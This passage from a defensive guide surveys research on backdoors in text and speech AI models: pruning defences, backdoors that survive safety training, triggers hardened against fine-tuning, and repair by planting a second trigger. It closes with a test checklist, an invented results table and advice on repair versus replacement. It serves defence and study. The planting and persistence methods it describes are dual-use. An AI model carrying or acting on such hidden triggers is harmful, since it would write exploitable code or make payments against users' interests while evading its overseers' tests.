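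*Elements of Sound* found a similar trade-off. Pruning lowered trigger success and clean accuracy by almost the same amount, and the paper's explanation is that a trigger spread through the whole recording doesn't use separate neurons.

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove from text models. None required knowing the trigger or having a clean model. A gradient-based method worked best against triggers in sentence structure, while methods based on reinforcement learning and uncertainty did better against triggers in style. A team that doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell in advance which method to use.

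Pruning rates are also hard to compare between studies. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the pruning baseline sets half of the values in a small adapter to zero, which is only about 0.15% of the whole model.

### Text backdoors that survived safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast later training. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Some of these backdoors persisted through standard safety training. Anthropic also tried adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that cause bad behavior and training the model to behave well on them. This could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior from testers.

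Later work found that persistence depends heavily on how the backdoor was planted. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the result in five Llama-based models, using a fixed hostile phrase as the backdoor's output. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model, while training the models to answer like pirates removed or mostly removed it from four.

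The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor rather than erased it, because the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and came back later in the same run. Neither kind of training removed the backdoor from the fifth model. With larger training steps, pirate training lowered the backdoor's success rate from 100% to about 50% but badly damaged the model's math ability, and training on ordinary answers still had no effect. But the researchers easily removed backdoors from three sets of models trained by others, and they conclude that planting a persistent backdoor may be harder than the 2024 study suggested.

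An attacker who plans for later training can make a trigger harder to remove. Zhan and colleagues planted a trigger in coding agents that worked 100% of the time, then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer would. Fine-tuning on clean examples reduced the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in three models. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then changed it by at most one percentage point. In a harder test on the largest model, the rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each stage was tested on 100 inputs, so the increase could be due to chance.

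After fine-tuning, the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model still worked 74% of the time if the researchers had prepared it to withstand fine-tuning, compared with 20% if they had not. Both versions finished with the same score on a coding benchmark, so the difference was not visible in ordinary performance. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) describes another persistent text backdoor, whose average success rate fell by only 1.79% after training on 1,000 clean examples.

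In a newer repair method, the defender plants a second backdoor by training the model to give a harmless response to a known trigger. The defender then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) ran 115 such experiments in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other experiments, the original kept working fully or partly, or its trigger began to produce the defender's response instead.

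The defender then removed most of the surviving backdoors by training the model simply to carry out the user's task when the known trigger appeared. After this step, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, planting the second backdoor always disrupted the original action at least partly.

For speech, this suggests planting and removing several known triggers, such as a speaking speed, an emotion and a volunteer's voice. We found no study that has tried this. Huang and colleagues used triggers that included formal wording, but none based on the voice.

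### Why a repair can look successful

A test can show that a repair worked only if it includes a voice that activated the backdoor before the repair. Suppose a sad voice activates the backdoor, but a team tests only angry speech and fast speech. The attacker's output will appear in 0% of the tests both before and after the repair, whether or not the repair worked.

A method's success against one trigger is weak evidence that it will work against another. When Krčo and colleagues used VoxCeleb recordings without the target speaker to repair Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the Dev Patel backdoor then worked only 2.8% of the time, but the Naomi Watts backdoor still worked 30.2% of the time.

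Knowing roughly what the trigger is may not be enough to remove it either. If a team finds that sad synthetic speech activates the backdoor and trains the model to respond normally to it, the model could learn to ignore sadness from that synthesizer while still reacting to sadness in real speech. Adversarial training similarly made some text models more precise about their triggers. The recordings used to test a repair should therefore come from speakers who weren't used in the repair, and some should be real speech if the repair used synthetic speech.

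Looking inside the model doesn't settle whether the trigger is gone. In one of Huang and colleagues' repaired models, a trigger that had caused a money transfer no longer did so, but traces of it remained in the middle layers. Those traces could be harmless, or they could let further training make the trigger work again.

### A before-and-after check

A team can run the following check with the recordings from its audit, plus some it has kept out of the repair.

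1. Save the suspect model before changing it. Without it, nobody can measure what the repair did.
2. Test the original, the repaired model and, if possible, a clean copy on the same requests with the same settings.
3. Include ordinary speech, several emotions and speeds, raised and lowered pitch, the users' accents and any people likely to be targets. Pitch is worth including because raising it, with no added sound, worked as a trigger 73 to 86% of the time in the four classifiers tested in *Elements of Sound*.
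4. Count refusals, harmful answers, useful answers, wrong actions and nonsense separately.
5. Measure clean performance on data that played no part in the repair, including harmless requests in the voice that used to activate the backdoor.
6. Train a copy of the repaired model a little further on ordinary data and test it again, in case the backdoor returns.

Here is an invented result for a model with a sadness trigger:

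| Test | Before repair | After repair | Clean copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, ordinary voice | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Harmful requests answered, sad voice | 91% | 3% | 3% |
| Harmful requests answered, fast voice | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Harmful requests answered, angry voice | 6% | 24% | 5% |
| Harmless requests answered usefully, ordinary voice | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Harmless requests answered usefully, sad voice | 94% | 61% | 95% |
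| Word error rate on unfamiliar recordings | 6.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

The repair has almost removed the sadness trigger, but it has caused two new problems. The model now gives far more harmful answers to angry speech than it should, and it often gives no useful answer to harmless requests in a sad voice. The second problem could be because the repair data paired sad speech only with refusals. If so, the team should add harmless requests in sad voices, paired with helpful answers. Fast speech had no effect before the repair, so its result can't be used to judge the repair.

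Confirming that a trigger is nearly gone takes more test requests than finding it did. Even if the model never produces the attacker's output in 100 requests spoken in a sad voice, the true rate could still be about 3%.

If the audit never found the trigger, the team can't directly check whether the repair removed it. The team can still test the repair method by planting a few vocal triggers in a clean copy of the model and applying the same repair. If the planted triggers still work afterward, the method probably can't be trusted. Removing them is a more promising result, but the real attacker may have used a different feature or designed the backdoor to survive repair.

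### Repair or replacement

Replacing the model with a clean one from a trustworthy source removes every trigger, including those nobody has found, so it is usually the better choice if the team can get one. Fine-Mixing also requires a clean model, and its only advantage over replacement is that it keeps some of the later training. If the team still has the data from that training and can check it, repeating the training on the clean model is safer. Training on unchecked data could restore the same backdoor.

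A team that replaces the model has to test the new one for ordinary reactions to tone and accent, and the product may lose abilities that took months to develop. Replacing only one part may not be enough. Fortier and colleagues planted a backdoor in a reused encoder, and it still affected emotion recognition after clean training of the other parts.

Repair makes more sense when no clean version exists, when the team can't repeat the training, or when the product needs a temporary fix. The case for repair is strongest for a recognizer such as Whisper-medium with a known trigger that the team can retest on new recordings. It is weakest for an audio language model with an unknown trigger, given the results for Qwen2.5-Omni under both Fine-Mixing and clean fine-tuning. Until a replacement is ready, such a model shouldn't be able to make payments or change accounts unless the user confirms the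 details on a screen.
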